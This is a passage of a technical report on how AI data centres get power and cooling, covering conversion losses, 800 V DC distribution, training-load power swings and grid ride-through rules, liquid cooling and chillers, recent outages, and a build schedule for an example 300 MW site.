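Inside the rack, power supply units turn the alternating current into direct current at 48 to 54 V, and a copper bar carries it to the servers. Regulators on each circuit board lower the voltage to 12 V and then to the 0.6 to 0.8 V that a modern processor uses (Zahner, Habibi and Ferdowsi, 2026, *Emerging Vertical Power Delivery in AI Data Centers*).

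Every stage loses some power, and the losses multiply:

**share of power reaching the chip = efficiency of stage 1 × efficiency of stage 2 × … × efficiency of the last stage**

| Stage | Voltage | Efficiency | Left from 100 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building transformer | 34.5 kV to 480 V | 99% (assumed) | 99.0 MW |
| Backup supply | 480 V throughout | 96% (assumed) | 95.0 MW |
| Switchboards and cables | 480 V throughout | 99% (assumed) | 94.1 MW |
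| Rack power supply | 480 V to about 50 V | 96% | 90.3 MW |
| Regulators | 50 V to under 1 V | 90% (assumed) | 81.3 MW |

The rack figure comes from Ardestani and colleagues, who budget 4% for that loss, although their totals for a rack's power before and after conversion differ by nearly 6%. The other values are assumptions within the usual range for modern equipment. The value for the regulators is the least certain. Meta allows for a 15% loss in regulators that feed parts other than the processors, and if all regulators lost that much, only 77 MW would be left.

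Roughly a fifth of the power is therefore lost as heat before it can be used for computing. The 3 kW per chip already includes these losses, so they should not be subtracted again from the example site's 300 MW. The PUE covers losses in the first three stages, and the rack's power includes the rack supply's loss. The processors' regulator losses are probably included in the chip's 1.2 kW rating, since Meta's separate allowance leaves them out.

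At the example site, which has 209 MW of IT power, the first three stages lose about 13 MW, the power supplies in the racks lose 8 MW and the regulators lose 20 MW. The total loss is 41 MW, or 14% of the site's supply. Better equipment can recover a little of it. A backup supply that is 98% efficient instead of 96% would free about 4.5 MW, enough for 1,500 more chips.

### Why 50 volts is no longer enough

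For direct current, the current is simply the power divided by the voltage.

| Rack power | Current at 50 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (ordinary rack) | 200 A | 13 A |
| 130 kW (GB200 rack) | 2,600 A | 163 A |
| 1 MW (planned racks) | 20,000 A | 1,250 A |

Nvidia plans racks, called Kyber, that will each draw more than 1 MW. As a rough rule, a copper bar can carry about 2 A per square millimetre of cross-section, so 20,000 A would need a solid bar 10 cm wide and 10 cm thick. The power supplies and cables would also take up space needed for servers. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of data centre power systems, concludes that this high current, more than any wish for efficiency, is forcing a change of design.

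Nvidia introduced the replacement, 800 V direct current, in 2025. At sixteen times the voltage, the same power needs a sixteenth of the current and produces 1/256 of the heat in the same bar. Nvidia says that 800 V direct current needs 45% less copper than the 415 V alternating current now common in some buildings. Zahner and colleagues cite an overall efficiency gain of up to 5%, mostly from fewer power conversions. If the example site gained the full 5%, it would save about 11 MW, enough to run 3,700 chips.

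Some designs use ±400 V instead. One conductor is 400 V above ground and the other 400 V below, so there are still 800 V between them, but the insulation around each has to withstand only 400 V to ground.

The conversion to 800 V can happen in one of two places. A "sidecar", a cabinet beside the rack, can take ordinary alternating current and supply the rack with 800 V, which suits existing buildings. A new building can convert the power where it enters and distribute 800 V throughout.

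Direct current is harder to interrupt safely than alternating current. On the American grid, alternating current falls to zero 120 times a second, which helps a breaker put out the arc that forms when its contacts open. Direct current doesn't fall to zero on its own, so a site that uses it needs different breakers and more careful grounding.

Servers also have to step the voltage down further when the supply is 800 V. Early 800 V designs convert to 48 V inside the rack and then step the voltage down as before. A later option is to convert directly from 800 V to 12.5 V, which reportedly adds about 1% to efficiency and takes up 26% less area.

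Power is also lost in the last few centimetres before the chip. A chip using 1.2 kW at 0.8 V draws 1,500 A, and at that current a path with a resistance of only 0.05 milliohms wastes about 110 W. Zahner and colleagues expect processors to draw 2,000 A or more by 2028. They favour mounting voltage regulators underneath the processor instead of beside it. In their simulations, moving a regulator from 50 mm away to directly below the chip cut the path's inductance by nearly half. Inductance opposes changes in current, so lowering it lets the supply respond faster when an idle chip suddenly starts work.

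### Solid-state transformers

A conventional transformer is bulky because the grid's current goes through only 60 cycles a second, and slower cycles require the core to hold more magnetism. A solid-state transformer uses electronic switches to raise the frequency, so its core can be smaller. It converts the incoming alternating current to direct current, then to alternating current at a much higher frequency, which passes through a small transformer and is converted back to direct current. One unit could take 35 kV from the site's cables and deliver 800 V to the racks, replacing both the pad-mounted transformer and the rack's first conversion.

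No single switch can withstand 35 kV, so designers connect many small modules, in series on the grid side to share the voltage and in parallel on the rack side to share the current. Song and colleagues point out that the insulation in every module may still have to withstand the full voltage, however little of it the module handles, so adding modules eventually stops helping.

The IEEE, an engineering association that writes electrical standards, is still drafting one for solid-state transformers, so someone with chips in storage can't yet count on them to avoid the 11-month wait for pad-mounted transformers.

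### What is in use and what is scarce

In November 2026, Zahner and colleagues described the 48 V rack as the current design and 800 V as the next generation. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 racks, at around 120 kW, use the current design. Accelerators already in a warehouse almost certainly need a building with ordinary alternating current, and a building redesigned for 800 V would need added converters to run them. The choice between alternating current and 800 V matters more for a site that will open in several years, because a hall that suits today's racks may not suit the racks on sale by then.

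Some conversion parts are getting scarcer. *AI's power crunch hits Taiwan* (Li, 2026) reports that demand for power semiconductors and backup batteries is rising, chip factories have less spare capacity, and prices are climbing in the second half of 2026. Power semiconductors are the switches inside nearly every device in the conversion chain. Ordinary silicon is adequate at modest voltages, but silicon carbide and gallium nitride work better at 800 V. The new design therefore uses less copper but more of these advanced switches.

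Li gives no lead times, so there is little basis for adding a set number of months to a forecast. The effect of a shortage would depend on where the missing equipment is installed. Rack power supplies normally arrive as part of the rack, so a shortage of them delays delivery of the accelerators rather than leaving delivered ones idle. The central backup supply is part of the building, and if it is late, finished racks may have to wait for it. Sidecars and solid-state transformers move more of the conversion outside the rack, so with them a shortage of power semiconductors would be more likely to leave delivered chips without power.

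### Why training makes power swing

In an ordinary data centre, millions of small jobs start and stop at different times, so their total power draw changes slowly. A large training run is one job in which the chips calculate and then exchange results in step. They draw nearly their maximum power while calculating and little more than idle power while exchanging results. They also pause together when the operator saves a copy of the model.

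*EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 GPUs could draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, a drop of 80%. If the example site's chips did the same, their power draw would fall from 120 MW to 24 MW and return within seconds, repeatedly for months.

Generators respond too slowly to follow sudden jumps in demand, taking between one and 90 minutes according to Nvidia. Limits on how fast a large customer's power draw may change are therefore strict. Song and colleagues give limits of 10 MW a minute in Alberta and 60 MW a minute in Denmark.

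The rhythm of the swings can be as harmful as their size. Parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and small swings in power use at those frequencies can build up into larger oscillations. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (2025), Choukse, Warrier and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia examined power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. They found that the swings were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. That range overlaps with the frequencies at which long transmission lines can resonate (below about 1 cycle a second) and neighbouring power plants can oscillate against each other (1 to 2.5 cycles a second).

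The paper also warns that the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. By its own figures, those vibrations start at about 7 cycles a second, above the range where the swings were strongest. Abrupt swings also contain weaker components at higher frequencies, so some danger remains, but there is more reason to worry about lines and neighbouring plants.

In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that grew quickly, levelled off and stopped only when operators took the unit out of service. It did no serious harm, but Choukse and colleagues note that large training jobs could exceed the roughly 200 MW that drove it.

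### Three ways to steady it

Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three remedies.

| Remedy | What it does | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Gives chips filler work during pauses | Up to 5% of training speed, plus wasted energy | A fault in the filler can crash the training job |
| Chip settings | Stops each chip's power from falling below a floor | 10.5% more energy in simulation | The floor can't be higher than 90% of rated power |
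| Energy storage in the rack | Charges during pauses and discharges during calculation | Extra hardware and space; little wasted energy | Too small to cover the start and end of a job |

The software, called Firefly, checks each chip's activity every millisecond. When activity drops, it multiplies matrices and discards the results. The monitoring takes up many ordinary processors and is awkward in a rented data centre, because the cloud provider has to run its own program alongside the customer's. Meta's version runs filler work all the time, without monitoring, and reduces it when the real job needs the same circuits. The filler can add nearly 800 W per chip. Ardestani and colleagues report that this method removed the pulses from a site-wide training cluster and slowed the work by less than 3%.

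Nvidia built the chip settings into the GB200. An operator can choose how fast a chip's power may rise and fall, the lowest level it may drop to, and how long it stays there after work stops. The 10.5% figure comes from a simulation that applied a 90% floor to the H100 readings. The feature also wears out the hardware, so the chip records how much the feature has been used.

Lost speed is much more expensive than wasted electricity. At $2.40 per chip-hour, slowing 100,000 chips by 5% costs about $105 million a year, and Meta's 3% would cost $63 million. If the example site's IT equipment averages 180 MW, using 10.5% more energy costs about $10 million a year at 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, before any extra cooling. The filler software wastes a similar amount of energy and also slows the chips, so an owner whose chips support the settings should use the settings first. The floor raises the average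 draw but not the peak, so it doesn't reduce the number of chips the site can run.

Storage wastes the least energy and could also lower the site's peak demand. The amount of storage a site needs depends on which changes in power it has to smooth. Covering a one-second pause that cuts demand by 96 MW takes about 27 kilowatt-hours across the whole site, while spreading the example site's shutdown over 15 minutes, to stay within Southern Company's limit of 20 MW a minute, would take 37,500 kilowatt-hours. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage in the racks for the pauses, and chip settings or software for starting and stopping.

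Nvidia has added capacitors to the power supplies of the GB300 rack, but according to Jensen and colleagues these only smooth changes lasting up to about 60 milliseconds. Their design, EasyRider, adds a filter and a battery to each rack and spreads a sudden drop in power over 30 seconds or more without changes to the training software. They have built a 10 kW version, which is less than a tenth of what a GB200 rack needs. A large battery at the site's substation would also protect the grid, but the equipment between it and the racks would still be exposed to every swing.

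### When the voltage dips

Faults on the grid can also disturb a data centre. When lightning or a broken part short-circuits a power line, the voltage nearby drops until breakers cut off the line, usually within a tenth of a second. Utilities treat these dips as routine. A UPS responds by switching the servers to battery power, which keeps them running, as the data centre's owner wants. But when all the data centres in a region switch at once, the grid suddenly loses their demand, which causes problems.

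At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia. Automatic controls tried to restore the line three times from each end, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and the voltage in the area fell to 25–40% of normal. About 1,500 MW of demand disappeared, all from data centres.

NERC found that the utility's equipment had not disconnected any of the lost load. Most of the loss, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first. Many data centres had a control that moved the whole site to backup power after three dips within a minute. The site then stayed on backup power until someone switched it back by hand, which took hours. Neither the line's controls nor the data centres' had malfunctioned, but nobody had checked how they would interact.

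With so much demand gone, the grid had more generation than it needed. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 cycles a second, which was harmless, and voltage rose to 7% above normal before operators brought it down. A bigger loss can trigger further losses. In the record event of July 2026, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected first, according to PJM, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Jensen and colleagues cite an estimate by the Texas grid operator that losing 2,000 to 2,600 MW at once could destabilise the state's grid.

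Accelerators usually, but not always, keep running through all this. In May 2024, a data centre in Dallas switched to its batteries after a generator failed, and the batteries ran out before anyone restored the supply.

Data centre owners have had little reason to change the settings that switch their equipment to batteries during a voltage dip. Shalin Savalia, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that switching to a battery costs an owner nothing, while losing power to a rack is very expensive. Companies also reused designs across campuses, so thousands of devices now react to the same dip in the same way.

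### Rules since 2024

Texas has gone furthest, requiring large electronic loads since 1 August 2026 to stay connected through specified dips (known as ride-through). Cooper (2026) reports in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first sites built to the standard were about to open in November.

National rules for data centres are on the way, but the requirements for riding through dips in voltage or frequency will come last. In July, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory standards and file them by the end of 2026. The draft that passed its final ballot in October would apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent this first-phase proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability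 Requirements*). PJM expects the minimum ride-through requirements to follow in 2027.

A NERC alert of May 2026 calls on utilities to use a formal process before a data centre enters service. According to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026), this process should include checking the finished site against the computer model used to study it and, where feasible, testing it with and without its load.

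Savalia says that these tests include raising and lowering the voltage by 10% with the computers installed and running, so an owner would discover a failure when the racks are already in place. Sometimes a new setting fixes the problem, but Savalia warns that some sites need a design change that takes several years.

### Enough megawatts, but not at full load

A utility's limit on power swings can restrict how many of its chips a site can use, even if the site's grid connection is large enough. On a GB200 with the highest power floor, power can still vary between 90% and 110% of the chip's rating, a range of 240 W, because the chip can briefly exceed its rating. If the utility allowed swings of only 10 MW, a single training job could use about 41,700 of the example site's 100,000 chips. The rest could do unrelated work whose power use doesn't rise and fall in step, such as answering users'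 requests, but an owner who had built the site for one large training run could use less than half the chips for it. Adding filler software or energy storage would let the job use more chips.

The power supplies can also cause oscillations by themselves. A rack power supply keeps its output steady, so when the incoming voltage falls, it draws more current. That lowers the voltage further, and with thousands of units on the same cables, this can become a lasting oscillation. Song and colleagues describe one in Texas in October 2024, at 23 cycles a second and up to 50 MW from peak to trough, which investigators linked to old software in the power supplies. An operator with this problem may have to hold the site's power use at a level where the oscillation doesn't occur until the manufacturer has a fix.

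Power also goes unused, less visibly, when load is spread unevenly across switchboards. Ardestani and colleagues compared the load planned for each of Meta's main switchboards with the switchboard's capacity. On average, a switchboard had about 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. They estimate that this imbalance leaves 5–10% of the site's power unused. The example site would have 100 switchboards of that size. With the same average, it would have 16 MW to spare, enough in total for 5,300 more chips. But a rack of 72 chips needs 216 kW including its cooling, so a switchboard with 160 kW to spare could not power another rack.

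Meta could move some of the supporting equipment away from its most heavily loaded switchboards, but moving the GPU racks would have required re-laying the optical fibre. It recovered part of the unused power by measuring how much the racks actually drew. The readings from the rack power supplies were too high, and after correcting for this, Meta raised the cap on each chip from 960 W to 1,020 W, which made the work 2–3% faster.

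A site can also get less power than its owner requested because of how the utility expects it to behave in a fault. Under guidance from the Texas grid operator, planners who are unsure of a data centre's settings should assume that it will disconnect if the voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds, and that it won't reconnect. On that assumption, each of the July 2024 dips would have disconnected the example site. If the grid can't safely lose the site's 300 MW and the load of other nearby data centres all at once, planners may approve only part of the site's load. Owners can avoid this by documenting what their equipment can withstand, since planners may use those figures instead under the same guidance.

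By February 2026, Texas had approved 3,058 MW of large users to switch on that were not yet operating, while another 5,728 MW were operating, according to slides from a conference held by NERC (2026). The slides don't break down the reasons, and many of the idle sites may have been unfinished.

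## Removing the heat

The example site's cooling system has to carry about 209 MW of heat outdoors, as much as its IT equipment draws in electricity. One formula gives the flow of air or water a rack needs:

**heat removed per second = mass flow × specific heat × temperature rise**

Mass flow is the kilograms of fluid passing through each second. Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by 1 °C, about 4.2 kilojoules for water and 1.0 for air. To carry away 130 kW while warming by 10 °C, water has to flow at 130 ÷ (4.2 × 10) = 3.1 kilograms a second, or about 190 litres a minute. A pipe a few centimetres wide can deliver that.

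| Rack | Water, warming by 10 °C | Air, warming by 15 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 kW (ordinary) | 14 litres a minute | 0.6 cubic metres a second |
| 40 kW | 57 litres a minute | 2.2 cubic metres a second |
| 130 kW (GB200) | 190 litres a minute | 7 cubic metres a second |
| 1 MW (planned) | 1,430 litres a minute | 56 cubic metres a second |

The front of a rack is about 60 cm wide and a little over two metres tall. Moving 7 cubic metres of air a second through it would take a 20 km/h wind even if the rack were empty, and servers fill nearly all of it. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that implies 10 cubic metres a second for this rack. The figure is higher because air passing through real servers warms by less than 15 °C.

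The fans would also use a lot of electricity. Fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, so doubling the airflow takes eight times the power. When Google moved its TPUs from air to liquid cooling in 2018, the pumps needed less than 5% of the power that fans would have used for the same chips, according to *Evolution of Google's IT Liquid Cooling* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2025).

Air cooling can remove a little more heat if the rack's rear door contains a radiator cooled by chilled water. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the limit of these doors at 30–40 kW per rack, or somewhat over 50 kW with extra fans, which is far less heat than a GB200 rack produces.

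### From the chip to the outdoors

Inside the rack, coolant flows through very narrow channels in copper plates that sit directly on the chips. Hoses connect the plates to a manifold, a pipe with a branch for each server. Quick-disconnect fittings seal themselves when a technician removes a server, so the rest of the rack can keep running.

The coolant then goes to a coolant distribution unit, which contains pumps and a heat exchanger. There, the heat passes into the building's water through thin metal walls that keep the two liquids separate. This lets the operator keep the coolant much cleaner than the building's water, which matters because dirt can block the channels in the plates.

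*Project Deschutes* (Kabbani, 2025) describes Google's newest cooling unit, which removes 2 MW of heat with a flow of 500 gallons (1,900 litres) a minute and uses 74 kW itself. One unit could serve 15 GB200 racks, so the example site would need 93 units. Each missing unit would leave 1,080 chips idle unless the owner had a spare. An earlier Google design puts six pump modules in one cabinet and needs only five at a time. It also has its own battery backup, because the chips would overheat very quickly if the pumps stopped while the servers were running.

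The building's water has to release its heat outdoors, commonly through a dry cooler or a cooling tower. A dry cooler is a large radiator with fans. It uses no water once its pipes are full, but it can't make the water colder than the outside air. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water, which can cool the rest below the air temperature in dry weather.

A chiller can produce cold water in any weather, but uses more electricity. Inside it, a refrigerant boils at low temperature and absorbs heat from the building's water. A compressor then squeezes the vapour until it is hotter than the outdoors, so it gives up its heat and turns back into liquid. Large water-cooled chillers remove 15 MW or more each, so the example site would need about 14. If one arrived late, it would delay the use of about 7,000 chips.

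Epoch AI looks for this equipment in satellite images. It counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha and estimated that they remove 210 MW, almost exactly what the example site needs. A permit document gave nearly the same figure. But misidentifying the equipment can make the estimate badly wrong. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers, its model gave an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

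### Why warmer coolant helps

In a traditional air-cooled data centre, chillers supply water at 7 °C to keep the air entering the servers at 22 °C. That water temperature comes from office air conditioning. Outdoor air is rarely cold enough to cool water that far, so the chillers run for most of the year.

Parker (2026) reports in *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, an article on Nvidia's own blog, that Nvidia's Rubin racks accept coolant at up to 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C. The chips still run at full speed because the cold plates keep them within their temperature limits. Parker says Rubin is the first generation with no fans, so halls for GB200 racks still need some air cooling.

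Google's specification for its coolant unit sets an "approach" of 3 °C, which is the difference between the temperature of the coolant it supplies and that of the building's water. Supplying coolant at 45 °C therefore requires building water at 42 °C. If a dry cooler can bring that water to within 7 °C of the outside air, a Rubin site using 45 °C coolant can leave its chillers off until the outdoor temperature reaches 35 °C.

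In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said of the new racks that "no water chillers are necessary", and shares in some chiller makers fell by as much as 10%. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers — but data centers do* (2026) disagreed. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nvidia's head of data centre cooling told Parker that sites in some climates might need chillers for perhaps 1% of the year. Running chillers so rarely would save nearly all the electricity they use, but the owner would still have to buy them or turn chips off for about 88 hours a year.

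Those hours matter because a dry cooler loses capacity quickly in the heat. With its fans and pumps at full speed, the heat it can remove is proportional to the gap between the water it must supply and the outside air. Suppose a site for 100,000 Rubin chips has only dry coolers, which can handle the full load at 35 °C while supplying water at 42 °C:

| Outdoor temperature | Gap | Share of heat removed | Chips running at full power |
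|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 7 °C | 100% | 100,000 |
| 37 °C | 5 °C | 71% | 71,000 |
| 40 °C | 2 °C | 29% | 29,000 |

A heatwave only 5 °C above the design temperature would shut down most of the site. The owner could avoid this by installing chillers, larger dry coolers or water sprays for the coils beforehand. Parker acknowledges that cooling a site in Phoenix is very different from cooling one in the Scottish Highlands.

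Extreme heat has already stopped servers in a mild climate. In July 2022, Google and Oracle shut down machines in British data centres after cooling problems, which Oracle blamed on unseasonal temperatures, according to The Verge Today's *Google cloud oracle servers outage uk cooling failure*. Hot days also strain the grid. Bove (2026) reports that PJM received emergency authority in May 2026 to cut power to data centres during unusually warm weather. A site that can run all its chips in January may therefore be unable to do so in July.

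Building a hall that can only supply warm coolant would be risky. Padilla and Iyengar expect hotter chips to need faster flow, higher pressure and colder coolant, whereas Nvidia has moved towards warmer coolant with Rubin. An owner who leaves out chillers today saves money but may be unable to install some later chips.

### Liquid-cooled racks in air-cooled halls

Most existing data centres can't take these racks. In a 2025 Uptime Institute survey, more than 80% of respondents said their facility had no rack above 30 kW, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Why AI Chips Need Plumbing* (2026). Converting a hall means running pipes to every rack and finding floor space and power for the pumps, often while customers' computers are running in the same room.

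Meta discovered the problem during construction. In December 2022 it paused work at Huntsville, Alabama; Temple, Texas; and Kuna, Idaho, and dropped two of three planned buildings in Denmark, to switch to a design suited to AI. It took $1.3 billion in charges for abandoned data centre assets that quarter. Work at Temple and Kuna restarted about ten months later. Meta was changing its plans and did not leave delivered chips in a warehouse, but an owner who already had the chips would have faced a similar wait.

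An owner can avoid the pipework by cooling the chips with liquid and then releasing the heat into the hall's air. Meta does this with cooling cabinets at its 150 MW site. *Introducing Brazos* (Padilla and Iyengar, 2026) describes Google's smaller version, Brazos. Technicians can install it one rack at a time, whereas changes to a whole facility can take months.

But three Brazos units together remove only 60 kW, less than half the heat of a GB200 rack. The hall's air conditioning also still has to remove the same amount of heat. A hall with 5 MW of air cooling could support at most 38 GB200 racks this way, or about 2,700 chips, so the example site's owner would need 37 such halls. This is a reasonable way to start using a few thousand idle chips in spare space, but using 100,000 would require a very large empty data centre.

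### Filling, testing and leaks

After the pipes are finished, the cooling system still has to be tested before racks can go in. In the sequence that Padilla and Iyengar describe at Google, builders first prepare the floor, piping and power, and then install the coolant units. Technicians test for leaks, fill the loops, purge them and check the pumps, sensors and alarms before the servers arrive. Google developed some of the tools for this work because they were not available off the shelf. A late electricity supply can also delay these tests, because the pumps need power.

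Once the racks are running, operators have to filter the liquid regularly and watch for corrosion and bacteria. Mainali (2026) points out in *The Hidden Signals Inside a Liquid-Cooling System* that chip temperatures can stay steady while a filter clogs, because the pumps work harder to compensate. By the time the chips get hotter, the pumps may have no spare capacity left.

Nvidia's first GB200 racks had trouble with heat and leaks. In late 2024, The Information reported that the chips overheated when 72 of them ran together in a rack, and that Nvidia had asked suppliers for several design changes (Data Center Dynamics carried the story). Huang denied that the racks were overheating. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta nevertheless cut some orders, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's data center customers are postponing Blackwell chip orders due to overheating*. Microsoft had planned to install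 at least 50,000 of the new chips at a site in Phoenix, but OpenAI, which was going to use them, asked for the previous generation instead.

Suppliers had largely fixed the problems by the spring. They began shipping racks at the end of the first quarter of 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GB200 production ramps up after suppliers tackle AI server overheating*. The delay of several months held up chip deliveries, so for a while some buyers had halls ready but were still waiting for racks.

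The leaks were more likely to leave delivered chips idle. Tom's Hardware reported later in 2025 that coolant was still leaking in GB200 racks already shipping in large numbers. A leak can take all 72 chips in a rack out of service while technicians drain and repair the rack. If 1% of the example site's racks were out of service at any given time, about 1,000 chips would be idle. The reports don't include a failure rate, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

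Google's experience suggests that operators can control leaks. It had about 1 GW of liquid-cooled equipment by 2024 and reports that the fleet has been available 99.999% of the time since 2020, which is equivalent to about five minutes of downtime a year. A company installing its first liquid-cooled racks will probably do worse, because Google designed its own chips, racks and coolant units and had several years to correct its mistakes.

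### When the cooling fails

A running site can lose its cooling without warning. Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026) describes the best-documented recent case at an AI cloud company. At about 08:30 UTC on 19 August 2026, a storm disabled the chilled-water system at a data centre in the central United States, along with the building management system that should have raised the alarm.

Nebius' dashboards showed temperatures rising from 09:15, but nobody had set an alert for room temperature. Engineers learned of the problem an hour later, when components began to overheat. Between 10:40 and 11:00, power systems in the racks shut down automatically, and the air entering the servers reached 58.5 °C. About a third of the region's virtual machines stopped.

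The building's operator ran the cooling by hand and stabilized the temperature about six hours after the storm. Restoring the computers took much longer. Nebius had designed its automatic recovery for isolated failures, so it tried to recover each machine only once, and most attempts failed. Nebius had restored all the GPUs that customers had reserved by the next morning, about 24 hours after the cooling stopped. At the example site, an outage of that length would lose about $5.8 million of computing.

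Stargate Abilene had a longer outage in early 2026, when winter weather disrupted its liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days, according to Tom's Hardware. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* reported that the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, the site's developer. Some coverage linked the outage to Oracle and OpenAI's decision in March not to expand the campus. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) instead attributed the decision to financing and OpenAI's changing needs. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reported that extra power was at least a year away.

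Only two of Abilene's eight buildings were finished by then, and together they had room for roughly 100,000 chips. If all of those chips stopped for three days, the lost computing was worth about $17 million at $2.40 per chip-hour. Leaving the same chips idle for a year while waiting for power would cost about 120 times as much. The site recovered and grew to an estimated 824 MW of IT power by November (Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*).

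General-purpose data centres have had similar failures:

- In November 2025, a chiller plant failed at a CyrusOne site near Chicago and halted futures trading at CME Group for over 10 hours. CyrusOne later added cooling capacity, according to Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures*.
- In May 2026, a cooling failure cut power to servers at an Amazon site in northern Virginia (CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*). Amazon needed 26.5 hours to restore the cooling and hardware, according to IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026).
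- In July 2026, a fault on the Dutch grid disrupted the power and cooling at a Google site and affected cloud services there for nearly 15 hours, as reported by Oladimeji (2026), in *Power and Cooling Failure Causes Google Cloud Outage in Netherlands*.
- In August 2026, two disturbances on the grid 25 minutes apart caused a series of chiller failures at a RadiusDC site in Phoenix (1GServers' *RadiusDC PHXDC01 Cooling Outage* (2026)).

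The Dutch and Phoenix cases show that battery backup for the servers isn't enough. If the chillers trip while the batteries keep the chips running, heat builds up in the building.

### Water or electricity

Evaporating water can reduce the electricity used for cooling. Parker puts the water use of a conventional system with cooling towers at 2.6 million gallons, or about 10 million litres, per megawatt each year. The figure comes from a company selling an alternative, but it is physically plausible. Evaporating a litre of water absorbs about 2.4 megajoules, so removing 1 MW of heat all year takes 13 million litres. A site that averages three-quarters of its maximum load would need about 10 million litres per megawatt of that maximum.

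The table gives rough figures for the example site's 209 MW of IT power. Water-cooled chillers remove about seven units of heat for each unit of electricity, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. The figures for air-cooled chillers are based on an assumed efficiency of half that.

| Cooling system | Electricity for chillers at peak | Water per year |
|---|---|---|
| Water-cooled chillers with towers | 30 MW | 2 billion litres |
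| Air-cooled chillers | 60 MW | Almost none |
| Dry coolers with 45 °C coolant | None, except on the hottest days | Almost none |

The 30 MW difference between the two kinds of chiller would power about 10,000 more chips. At $2.40 per chip-hour, their computing is worth about $210 million a year. Even at $2 a cubic metre, the towers' water would cost only about $4 million a year, so an owner with idle chips and too little power has a strong reason to evaporate water. ITPro's *Google talks up new Texas data center that uses minimal water* also explains that the industry uses water to save power.

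The local water supply may not support evaporative cooling. On a hot day at full load, the example site would evaporate around 7.5 million litres, at the time of year when other users also need the most water. Song and colleagues report that a utility near Detroit suspended water to one data centre for 12 months in 2026. A site that depends on cooling towers can't run without water, however much electricity it has. Abilene's air-cooled chillers avoid that risk but use more power.

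Dry coolers and warm coolant would largely remove the choice, at least for new sites in cool places. They don't help an owner with chips already in storage if those chips need colder coolant, or if the building already has its chillers and towers.

### Cooling delays compared with power delays

Wood Mackenzie regularly surveys lead times for transformers and switchgear, but nobody seems to publish an equivalent series for chillers and coolant units. Indirect evidence suggests that cooling equipment usually arrives sooner than large transformers, for which an ordinary buyer waits more than two years. xAI had its 140 MW site in Memphis running in 122 days, using liquid cooling and rear-door radiators, so it must have obtained enough cooling equipment within about four months of starting or ordered it beforehand.

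Cooling equipment is also easier to make in quantity than transformers. A site needs dozens of identical coolant units, while factories build, on average, only slightly more than one large transformer per design. Eight manufacturers had shown prototypes of Google's 2 MW coolant unit by November 2025, and Google has published the specifications so that others can make it. Having more suppliers doesn't guarantee quick delivery, though. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues reported that quick disconnects, small parts that a rack needs to connect to its coolant, were in short supply in early 2025.

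Building a data centre, including its cooling, typically takes 18 to 36 months, while grid work takes 5 to 10 years, according to Song and colleagues. These are broad international ranges, and the grid figure is longer than most American estimates, but they still suggest that a site designed for liquid cooling will usually have its cooling ready before its full grid connection.

None of the cases here shows cooling alone keeping a purpose-built AI site closed for a year. The outages lasted from hours to days, and the problems with the GB200 racks took several months to fix. Cooling limited use for longer where the building had the wrong design, as at Meta's sites. Shorter delays are probably underreported, because customers notice when a running cloud fails but seldom hear that a new hall failed its leak test.

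In a new liquid-cooled hall, cooling therefore seems a likely cause of delays of weeks or a few months, while power is the likelier cause of a delay of years. In an air-cooled hall, cooling is the limiting factor for GB200 racks until the owner has installed and tested a way to cool them.

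## Finding the step that sets the opening date

An owner can arrange power, transformers, halls and cooling at the same time. The utility can study the grid connection while a factory makes the transformers and builders pour concrete. But some tasks have to wait for others, and the chain of dependent tasks that takes longest sets the opening date. Project planners call this chain the critical path.

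### A schedule for the example site

The schedule below counts months from the decision to build. The grid connection takes 48 months, the low end of the planning range for large American sites. The transformers take 30 months to arrive and three to install. The other durations are assumptions.

| Task | Can start | Months needed | Ends in month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | At once | 9 | 9 |
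| Grid connection | At once | 48 | 48 |
| Substation transformers | At once | 33 | 33 |
| Construction | After land and permits | 14 | 23 |
| Cooling, installed and tested | After construction | 3 | 26 |
| Racks, installed | After cooling | 3 | 29 |
| Final tests | After everything else | 1 | 49 |

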